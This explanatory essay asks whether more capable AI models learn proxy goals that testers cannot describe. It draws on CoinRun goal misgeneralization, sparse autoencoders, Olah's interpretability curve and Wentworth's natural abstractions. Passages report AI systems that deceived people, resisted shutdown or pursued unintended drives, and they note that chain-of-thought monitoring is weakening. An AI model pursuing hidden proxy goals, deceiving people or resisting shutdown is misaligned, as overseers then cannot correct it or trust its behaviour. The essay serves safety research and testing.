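# Whether more capable AI models adopt proxy goals that human concepts cannot describe

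## Proxy goals, learned features and what counts as describable

A proxy goal is an aim that earned an AI system reward in training because it coincided with the goal its developers intended, but that can diverge from that goal in other situations. Developers look for proxy goals by testing a system in new situations, which they usually choose with particular proxies in mind. This can work for a proxy such as "go to the right-hand side of the screen", but it may fail for one based on a property of the input that people have never noticed and have no word for.

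Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are more likely to adopt proxy goals that human concepts cannot describe. Some expect capable models to outgrow human concepts, partly because most possible functions have no short description. Others expect them to settle on roughly the concepts people have, because models and people learn about the same world. A middle position is that models and people agree about ordinary cases but disagree about strange ones.

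### The CoinRun agent

The standard example of a proxy goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents handle levels they haven't seen before. The character starts at the far left of each level, a coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles in between kill on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a practically unlimited number of them.

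Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. During training, the coin was worth 10 points and always stood at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

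In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions in every level, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. Moving the coin is a held-out shift, a test situation unlike those in training, chosen so that the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour. The agents showed goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a proxy goal. An agent that got stuck would have shown a failure of capability instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same example and distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers or users give the system is itself a poor stand-in for what they want. CoinRun is not a case of misspecification because its reward was correct.

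Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some proxy must track the goal in training but diverge from it in the test. These conditions don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy, but the researchers expect it to when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it rests on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often along the way. Another of their games rewarded agents only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to gather keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to gather keys they had no use for.

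### Why testers usually have to think of the proxy first

A tester has to know which goals a held-out shift should distinguish before building it. Moving the coin distinguishes "get the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from "go to the wall", because the last two lead the agent to the same place.

Langosco and colleagues had reason to suspect that the agent's proxy goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level. The agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. So the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, while the critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall.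 The actor and critic had learned different proxies, which the researchers discovered only by making a further guess and designing a test for it.

The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization has the same dependence. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, or it comes from a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the test is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable on average. The definition worked well on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. But the calculation needs a list of possible goals, and the researchers supplied one consisting of every accessible square on the grid. A goal missing from such a list gets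 no probability, however well it would explain the behaviour.

Even the right test can give misleading results, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on solving the problem, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The difference may come from the standard agent's learned skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

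The known remedy also depends on someone noticing what needs to vary in training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper on why correct specifications do not ensure correct goals, reports a similar result: agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to follow it wherever it was. Both fixes vary the coin's position because the researchers knew that position was the problem.

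*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that learned a cue the researchers could not identify. The researchers trained the networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, something clinical experts often cannot do. On chest X-rays the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) None of the explanations the researchers could think of accounted for this result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Removing the information about bone density barely reduced the networks' performance. These networks had no hidden goal, because predicting race was the task they were trained on. But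 a diagnostic model could learn the same cue without being trained to predict race, and a tester who checked only body-mass index, disease and bone density would miss it.

Some tests do not require researchers to name the proxy. Looking inside the model may be one such test. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's account of the interpretability researcher's thinking, lists it as a way to catch a dangerous proxy before deployment.

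### Representations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, at a series of layers. The pattern of activations for an input is the model's representation of it. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes and can use. *Position* (2025) instead calls any single number in a representation a feature, and reserves "interpretable feature" for one whose values track the presence of a single concept. Under either definition, a network can rely on a feature that matches no human concept.

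Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) defines as a model encoding more features than its representation has dimensions. A model can do this if only a few features are active at once. Each feature then corresponds to a direction among the activations, which is a particular weighted mixture of many neurons.

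A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, reads the model's activations and assigns a strength to every entry in a large learned dictionary of features. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the dictionary's directions in proportion to their strengths:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the pattern of activations, b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature and each f is that feature's strength on this input. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt pattern plus a penalty on the total strength. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so a few features have to account for each input.

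*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. Many features were easy to recognize, such as one that responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

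An SAE does not give a definitive list of a model's features, and Templeton and colleagues call their own set incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a more basic limit: if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only learns to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In CoinRun, for example, if every level in the data has its coin at the end wall, an SAE has no more basis than the agent had for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

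### Grades of describability

A feature is human-describable if one can convey it to a person. It helps to separate three grades of difficulty in doing so.

The easiest features to convey are those people already have a word for, like the Golden Gate Bridge. The word has to be one that people understand. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine introducing "gloobish" to mean whatever feature an AI system picks out when its red light flashes. Anyone can coin such a term without learning anything about the feature.

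The next grade is features that have no word of their own but that people can paraphrase or show by examples, such as "code with a security hole in it". *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a test researchers use for this grade. A language model reads examples that activate a feature, writes a description, and then predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. A paraphrase can also be partly right. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, eye doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina at better than chance. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* gives an AUC of about 0.78 for a formula using describable measurements, such as the angle of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc,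 against 0.93 and 0.97 for deep networks. The figures come from different groups of patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the describable measurements seem to capture a good part of the cue, though not all of it.

Features that people can learn only through practice and correction are harder still. Sorting day-old chicks by sex was long a textbook example. Professionals interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) said they had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and years to learn all the rare types. The two psychologists watched an expert at work and noticed that the key was whether one tiny bump was convex rather than flat or concave. They explained this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Novices who had scored 60.5% on a set of deliberately difficult pictures scored 84% after reading it, while novices without the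 sheet did not improve. Professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. They do far better with live birds, so the sheet did not replace their training, but it does show that a feature's grade can change once somebody finds the right description.

An alien concept here means a feature that a model uses reliably but that people have no word or short paraphrase for. People can still be taught some alien concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) use the phrase "alien, but learnable" in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* for chess concepts that grandmasters learned from a machine.

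A concept that no human mind could hold would be a different matter. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if the ways it forms concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI map-maker that keeps revising its own methods until people cannot understand its maps at all. Such cases are possible in principle but hard to establish, because a failure to teach a concept may only mean that nobody has found the right way to teach it. McGinn grants that a long record of failure suggests closure but does not prove it.

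Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that people can be unable to grasp a true theory intuitively and still be able to state it. This matters for testing because a tester with an accurate description of when a feature is active can build a test from it without understanding the concept intuitively.

### More features and less coverage

People often conflate the claim that stronger models have more features with the claim that more of their likely proxy goals are ones humans cannot describe. The first could be true even if the second is false.

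A larger set of features can be at least as easy to put into words as a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions in their 1-million-feature dictionary, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in their 34-million-feature dictionary. Both dictionaries describe the same model, which shows how much the number of features depends on the tool used to find them. Bricken and colleagues split one layer of 512 neurons into as few as 512 and as many as 131,072 features, and took no position on whether features are real components of a model or a convenient description of it.

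The important measure for safety testing is coverage, the share of the proxies training is likely to produce that a given set of tests would expose. A model with a larger share of indescribable features can still be easier to test. As an invented example, suppose a small model has 1,000 features, 100 of them indescribable, and a large model has 10,000, with 4,000 indescribable. Suppose also that training tends to build goals out of the 50 features that best predict reward. If people can describe all 50 in the large model and only 40 in the small one, the small model is harder to test. The real numbers would depend on which proxies agents are most likely to learn, a question that Langosco and colleagues left to future work. Coverage can also be poor when every proxy is describable, because testers may not think of the right one.

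Most studies vary a model's scale, meaning its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, and infer from scale how capable the model is. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may well have narrowed while machines were approaching human performance, but that it will probably widen again as machines surpass people. They therefore reject the argument that further scaling will close the gap because larger models trained on more data have come to share more concepts with people. If they are right, a trend measured across models of increasing size that are all below human level at a task could reverse in models above that level.

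## The view that capable models outgrow human concepts

### Olah's curve

In 2019 Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected models to become easier to understand as they improved, and harder again once they passed human level. Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which graphs interpretability against model strength. The post is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of what he thought.

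The simplest models are easy to interpret. A linear regression has one coefficient for each input, which shows how much that input counts. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret. Olah's explanation is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task needs, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match. As capacity grows further, the concepts become crisper. Olah found, for example, that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was more interpretable than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. He thought this trend would last until around human-level performance, when models would start moving to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". "Crisp" here means that the concept picks out a definite property.

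A reader asked where the curve would place AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Olah had not examined it and called his answer "wild speculation", but he thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. He said that even ordinary image classifiers have unfamiliar abstractions, and that studying them had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could still understand the Go program's abstractions with effort. He pictured the curve's downward slope as abstractions that are extremely useful once internalized but "take more and more effort to understand". On this view, people could still learn many of the concepts just past the peak. Hewitt and colleagues assume the same when they propose new words for machine concepts.

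Olah had evidence for the rising part of the curve, from comparing image classifiers, but the fall was a hypothesis. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed the post, thought that even the evidence for the rise was weak, because nobody could say how the networks built their apparent concepts. And when researchers searched widely enough for the image that most activates a given neuron, they got bizarre pictures that resembled nothing, which suggested to Filan that people did not know what the neurons represented. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still be hard to recover. People understand one another's concepts well, for example, but neuroscientists cannot read those concepts off the brain's wiring. So if researchers found very strong models hard to interpret, as Olah's hypothesis predicts, the cause might be alien concepts or ordinary ones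 that their tools had failed to extract.

Hubinger suspected that the fall in interpretability depends on who oversees the model. He thought interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high point if AI assistants helped the human overseer.

### From unfamiliar concepts to hidden goals

Olah's curve is about how well people can understand a model's concepts. Using it to argue that models adopt proxy goals that testers miss requires four claims, some with stronger evidence than others.

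1. More capacity lets a model draw distinctions that people do not draw. Models certainly draw some: the X-ray networks that predicted patients' race used a cue that nobody could identify. But that result came from networks doing one narrow task, and it does not show that stronger models rely on such cues more.
2. Training favours whichever distinctions improve prediction or reward. This is simply how training works. The further assumption is that, past human level, the useful distinctions still left to find are mostly ones people lack.
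3. A goal can form around any feature that tracked reward. Langosco and colleagues showed this for walls and keys, which have names. Nothing in reinforcement learning depends on a feature having a name, so an unnamed one should work as well, but that is an inference from the named cases.
4. Tests that people write in human terms will miss such a goal. They will if they leave the unnamed feature tied to the intended goal, just as moving the coin left "go right" tied to "go to the wall". A test can also break the tie by luck.

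This view depends mostly on the assumption that there are useful concepts left to find past human level. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago's existential risk laboratory, gives three reasons to believe this. First, there are many ways to divide the world into kinds, and the way people do it depends partly on human needs and human brains. Second, a system with a demanding task may find abstractions that serve it better. Third, the world's underlying nature may be very unlike the everyday picture, so a more accurate model would have to depart from that picture. However, developing and using new abstractions takes computation, so a more accurate model isn't always worth using. For example, people don't use quantum mechanics to aim a cannon. The essay predicts that the extra computation will matter less as systems become more advanced.

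The essay argues that AI systems are unlikely to replace human perceptual concepts with alien ones, but very likely to do so in theoretical subjects such as mathematics and physics. Once a system can recognize dogs by the features people use, there may be no better features to find. In fundamental physics, by contrast, people have already replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts with more useful ones. The essay also predicts new specialized concepts that, like "pawn" in chess, make sense only within some activity. These could matter a great deal for proxy goals, because much of the reward in training comes from artificial tasks such as games, where a useful regularity may have no counterpart in ordinary life.

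Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic researchers in AI safety, expects an AI to share some kinds of human concepts more than others. John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) quotes him as writing that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but Yudkowsky's comment on that post is more graded. He expects some overlap in concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find an AI thinking about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts to do with action, and least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", since an AI might have no concept of effort and might instead sort problems by how they yield to seven different kinds of method. Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective, so he takes little reassurance about goals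 from evidence that models and people share concepts of physical objects.

Wentworth, replying a year and a half later, agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally as people do. He thought it might still need the concept of what is easy for a human to understand, because that helps to predict humans. To show that an AI could be competent without using human concepts, he described an imaginary one that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model includes people, but it never uses the concept of a person in its reasoning. It could do well in a written exam by predicting which marks on the page would lead the grader, as a physical system, to record a high score. Wentworth does not expect real systems to work this way, and he gives only about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts. But the example explains why proponents of the view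 are not persuaded when a model talks fluently about human ideas.

### The counting argument

Another argument for the view is that almost all possible concepts are too complicated to describe. Suppose an input has 20 features, each either present or absent. There are then 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A yes/no concept gives an answer for every one of them, so the number of possible concepts is

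2^(2^20) = 2^1,048,576 ≈ 10^315,653.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of 20-word descriptions is

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94.

Most of those word strings are gibberish. Even if each one described a different concept, they would cover only about one concept in 10^315,559. Longer descriptions don't help much, because each would have to be about 67,000 words long, the length of a novel, for every concept to have its own. If a capable model's features were a random draw from all possible concepts, people could describe practically none of them.

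But training does not draw concepts at random, and it could not work if it did. Yudkowsky made this point himself in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), which works through the same kind of count for 40 features. A learner that treated every concept as equally likely would have to see the answer for every possible input, because it could not infer any answer from the others. He concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", where inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others.

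His example is a program that learns which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind. There are 24 possible kinds of day, and a concept can be any set of them, so there are 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts. If the program can only require a particular value for each attribute or ignore that attribute, it can represent only 109 of them. It can then learn from a handful of days, but it can never learn "sunny or warm" because its format cannot express that concept.

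A network that does well on inputs it hasn't met must likewise have a strong bias, and a raw count of possible concepts doesn't show which ones that bias favours. *Counting arguments in AI safety* defines such arguments with this condition, treating the more numerous kind of outcome as likelier only "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject a related argument. It holds that a trained AI will probably be a schemer, which hides its real aims to gain power later, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour.

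The reply rebuts the argument from the raw count, but it doesn't show that people can describe the concepts networks tend to learn. A single artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. With 20 binary inputs, it can compute at most 2^400, or about 10^120, functions. That is a tiny share of all possible concepts, and no more than about 10^26 times the number of 20-word strings. Some of these functions are easy to put into words, such as "at least 11 of the 20 features are present". Others depend on 20 unrelated weights, which a network can store easily but a person would find tedious to convey. Arithmetic can't determine how often a concept that is simple for a network also has a short description in a human language.

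### Many routes past human level

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, independently made a forecast similar in shape to Olah's curve. He summarizes it in the Alignment Newsletter, writing that AI systems will probably become more interpretable as they start to use the concepts people use. Sufficiently intelligent systems will eventually find better concepts that are alien to people, but systems that are, say, ten times more intelligent than people will probably still use human-understandable ones. People could then delegate oversight of much stronger systems to these understandable systems.

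A commenter objected that this forecast assumes abstractions lie along a single line, so that every improving system must pass through human concepts. If abstractions can vary in many ways, a system passing human level needs concepts that predict as well as human ones, but they may be quite different. A navigator can give a ship's position by latitude and longitude or by distance and bearing from a harbour, and neither method is a step towards the other.

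The objection seems right about the geometry, and it also applies to Olah's curve, which has a single axis for model strength. But it doesn't show that the other routes lead to concepts people cannot follow. The navigator's two systems differ, yet anyone who knows one can learn the other in an afternoon. The commenter went further and claimed that an AI's abstractions would be nothing like human ones unless its designers copied the human brain in detail. That doesn't follow from there being many dimensions.

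Donald Hobson, arguing on the same side, cited image classifiers as evidence. Networks had reached about human performance on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, but often failed on different pictures from those that fool people. Shah replied that the same networks were far below human level on other visual tasks, and that strange concepts were enough for ImageNet only because the benchmark is narrow. Hobson then suggested comparing the networks with small children. If the networks' concepts were merely poor for lack of data, children should have similarly poor ones. If children's concepts were no better overall but clearly different, more than one set of concepts would have to exist at the same level of ability. He added that even a modest number of unfamiliar concepts would make a system hard to understand, for example if a third of its concepts were below human level,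 a third at that level and a third above it.

Shah's other reply was that people have missed the better concepts because they lacked the data, computation or some other resource needed to find them, and that an AI would face the same limit. This is most persuasive for systems with roughly human resources, and less so for systems that train on far more data than any person could read.

The 2026 philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a parallel argument about abilities. It predicts that AI systems will be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, sometimes within the same domain, rather than progressing in a line from narrow skill to human level and beyond. If so, a model has no single position on Olah's curve and could have alien concepts in protein chemistry but confused ones about kitchens.

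### Strange preferences

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the view to goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training gives an AI a tangle of drives that happened to produce good results, and that a much more capable AI will steer towards something people would find bizarre and worthless. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes their main analogy. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and people now like ice cream, which did not exist in their ancestors' environment.

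In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but write that "this doesn't help much". The AI's drives might be loosely related to human concepts without matching any of them as people mean them. They also warn against measuring an AI's alignment on a single scale, because an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time may do so for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to treat people well once it had more power.

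Critics usually question the evidence for this view. The same review calls the central claim "barely justified", and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, gives a more detailed reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Evolution could not make people care about genetic fitness directly, because until recently people had no such concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, so later training can build motives from those concepts. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. He also notes that the AI systems that had deceived people or resisted shutdown by the time he wrote had mostly done so for understandable reasons, such as finishing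 a task or protecting a value from their training. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a goal that seemed truly alien.

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that current systems have strange underlying motives and that stronger ones will too. He mainly disputes that such motives must make an AI unsafe. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI with odd motives could be safe if it refused to seize power in the situations it actually encountered. But he accepts that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, which is the part of the problem relevant to testing.

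Both sides mostly argue about whether an AI's preferences would be strange, which is a separate question from whether people could describe them. A liking for ice cream would have been a strange result of selection for genetic fitness, but it is easy to describe. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an unintended drive in current models, an apparent effort to keep psychotic people psychotic, is just as easy to describe. The analogy with evolution is therefore much stronger evidence that training produces unexpected proxy goals than that human concepts cannot describe them.

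### Pachocki on results that are harder to interpret

In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that "as the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret". He means the results of large training runs, which he regards as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. Two of the difficulties he describes are that training improves easily measured skills faster than others, and that it becomes harder to judge exactly how capable a system is as it overtakes people on more kinds of task. Neither is a finding about the concepts inside the models, so his remark is not evidence for the falling part of Olah's curve.

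Elsewhere in the essay, Pachocki thinks that smarter models work with higher-level concepts in settings increasingly unlike their training, and that people cannot assume the models will apply human principles there as a person would. He also reports that OpenAI is losing some of its ability to monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. This is partly because models have become much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. The unwritten reasoning may use ordinary concepts, but people cannot check this by reading it.

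## The view that capable minds settle on shared concepts

John Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong to expect AI models to have alien concepts, and he has developed the main theory behind the opposite view. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes some concepts so useful that most learners end up with them. If that is right, people already have or could learn most of a capable model's concepts, which should make its proxy goals easier to describe.

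### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains all the information that matters far away from it.
2. Human-compatibility. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
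3. Convergence. A wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear illustrates the first claim. It contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. Wentworth attributes this loss of detail to chaos. If balls bounce around in a closed box, the slightest uncertainty about where they started grows until nobody can predict their positions. Only quantities that never change stay predictable, such as the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. These are also the quantities that matter in the ideal gas law.

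Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He proposed to test them by simulating a realistic system in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether there is little of it and whether people recognize it. Convergence is a more mathematical claim, ideally settled by theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments. Experiments would probably still be needed to find out which theorems are worth proving.

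### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a precise account of what a shared concept could be. A latent is a variable that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the temperature of a gas for someone who tracks only molecules. A latent Λ is natural over two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

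The first condition, mediation, is that once the latent is known, neither part gives any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition, redundancy, is that either part alone is nearly enough to work out the latent:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁, and ε is a small permitted error. Temperature roughly meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Their molecules are unrelated apart from this shared temperature.

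A biased coin makes the conditions easier to check. Suppose someone flips it 1,000 times, and let the first 500 flips be one part and the last 500 the other. If the bias is unknown, the halves are related, because 400 heads in the first half make heads more likely in the second. Once the bias is known, the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. For redundancy, the share of heads in either half estimates the bias with a standard error of

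√(p(1 − p)/500) ≤ √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022

where p is the coin's true chance of landing heads. If p is 0.6, one half might give 0.59 and the other 0.62. Someone who lost half of the record would still know nearly the same thing about the coin.

The parts have to be large enough for this to work, since a single flip is weak evidence of the bias. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* applies the same reasoning to the concept "dog". Any one dog might have three legs, but two random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs give about the same information about dogs in general.

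Each half of the record gives the bias only approximately, so the bias does not fully meet the strict form of redundancy. As *$500 Bounty Problem* points out, 23 heads in 200 tosses make it fairly certain that the coin favours tails but leave the finer digits of the bias uncertain. A coarser latent does better on this condition. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and a latent that records only which face came up more often in the first batch. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this latent. But the latent fails mediation, because even among coins that favour heads, a batch with 95% heads makes another such batch more likely.

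Some compromise between the two conditions is nearly always necessary. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives the example of a random bit and an exact copy of it. The bit is then an exact natural latent. If noise replaces the copy with a fresh random bit 1% of the time, no exact natural latent remains, although each bit still carries 0.955 bits of information about the other.

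*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how small the errors can get. Suppose two observers each see a long run of flips of the same biased coin. The bias explains everything their runs have in common, but each run lacks about half a bit of information about the bias that the other would add. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2 = ½ bit however long the runs are. This is small compared with the roughly four bits that 500 flips provide about the bias if every bias was equally likely beforehand. Two observers with different views of the same thing can therefore have very similar concepts of it, though usually not identical ones.

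### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latents. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same list with a complicated neural network. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
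- They divide their observations into the same two parts.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent explains all the dependence between the two parts, so his latent must contain anything that each part determines on its own. If Alice's latent is natural, each part determines it, so Bob's latent does too. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

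The theorem also tolerates small errors in the two conditions:

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In the example with two batches of flips, suppose Bob's latent is the coin's bias and Alice's is the face that came up more often. The mediation error is zero, so the bias determines the more frequent face to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. If a person's concept of temperature is natural, and an AI predicts the gas equally well using a latent that explains the dependence between the gas's parts, then that latent must contain the information that determines the temperature. But it may also contain much more, up to the position of every molecule in one of the chunks, and a proxy goal could form around the extra information. To conclude that a person could work out the AI's concept, one has to assume that the AI's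 concept is also natural, over parts of the world that the person predicts as well as the AI does.

A model that is better than people at predicting something does not meet that assumption, and coming close to it may not be enough. Wentworth and Lorell themselves give an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, in which a channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2^50, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, which is very little for a system of this size. Yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's is empty.

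It is debatable how worrying this example is. Alice and Bob expect very different outputs, so the problem may be the measure that counts their predictions as close. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that latents built by a particular method stay similar when predictions are similar, but their bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

### Snow and other unfamiliar concepts

The hypothesis is compatible with an AI having concepts that people lack. Someone who has never encountered snow probably has no concept of it, but Wentworth argues that if you take them somewhere snowy, they will immediately recognize it as a distinct thing. He expects the same to be largely true of an AI's concepts, so that people will be able to use even the unfamiliar ones.

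*Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) summarises and critiques Wentworth's programme. It states the general claim behind this argument, that general-purpose learners, including people and advanced AI systems, can in principle learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant to them. If so, an AI's concepts should not be "fundamentally alien" to people.

Children learn words quickly, which gives the argument some support. A baby can learn a new word from a few examples, and Wentworth and Lorell infer that the baby must have done nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before hearing it. But this evidence, like the snow example, concerns people learning concepts that other people have, with similar brains and senses. The X-ray networks are a harder case, because researchers with the same scans could not identify the cue. This may be because nobody had isolated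 it for them, as the instruction sheet did for novice chick sexers. If the snow argument is right, people would learn the X-ray cue quickly once someone isolated it.

Wentworth makes an exception for AI systems with hardware large enough to handle abstractions that would not fit in a human brain. The DNA that trees of one species share is an example. It can count as a natural abstraction because people could work it out from any large group of the trees, but nobody could hold the whole sequence in mind. People can still store it on a computer and test a sample against it, which is often all they need to do.

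With this exception, Wentworth's view is closer to Olah's than the name of his hypothesis suggests. Both expect people to have trouble following the concepts of sufficiently powerful systems, though Olah expects the concepts to become unfamiliar and Wentworth expects them to become too large. Wentworth's exception has no definite threshold, so it is hard to say which future models it covers.

### Why training might favour shared concepts

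The translation theorem assumes that agents already have suitable latents and does not show that training produces them. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that it will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains all the dependence between two parts, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals on its own, so a system that must not rely too heavily on any single input should tend to track it.

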